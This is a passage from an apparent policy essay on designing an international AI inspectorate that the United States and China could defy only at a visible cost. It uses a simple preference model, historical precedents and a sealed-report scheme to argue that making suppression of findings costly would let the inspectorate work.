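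The remaining option is an inspectorate that cannot stop the two powers from defying it but makes their defiance visible and damaging to them. Suppose the powers prefer 20 and 25 in the 0 to 100 model, and the rules let them suppress a finding together but not rewrite it. They would suppress anything above 50, including the finding of 55. If the embarrassment and retaliation from open suppression hurt each of them by the equivalent of 10 points, they would tolerate findings of up to 60, and the finding of 55 would become public. An inspectorate can therefore succeed without being able to defeat the two powers, as long as suppressing a finding would hurt them more than its publication would.

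The size of that damage is hard to predict. The commission in Vietnam published a critical report in 1962, and neither side changed its behaviour much. The United States has put up with a lot of criticism over its sanctions on the International Criminal Court. But a finding about AI might attract more attention at home. Choussat and Khoja point out that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for international tools to pace AI development, and some of them might refuse to work on a project that an inspectorate had exposed. Investors and voters could react too, although the Chinese government can suppress domestic criticism much more easily than the American government can.

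This third approach seems the best if the powers will agree to it. It gives other countries information they would not get from a council of two or from mutual inspection, and it works at least as well as either when the powers are rivals. Its main disadvantage is that the powers may refuse to join because it would be hard to control. If negotiators had to give something up, they should give the powers more say over the budget and the choice of the head before letting them edit or suppress findings.

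If the United States and China insisted on inspecting each other, they could still deposit sealed copies of their inspectors' reports in a third country, which would publish them after five years. Neither government could then be confident that a joint cover-up would last.
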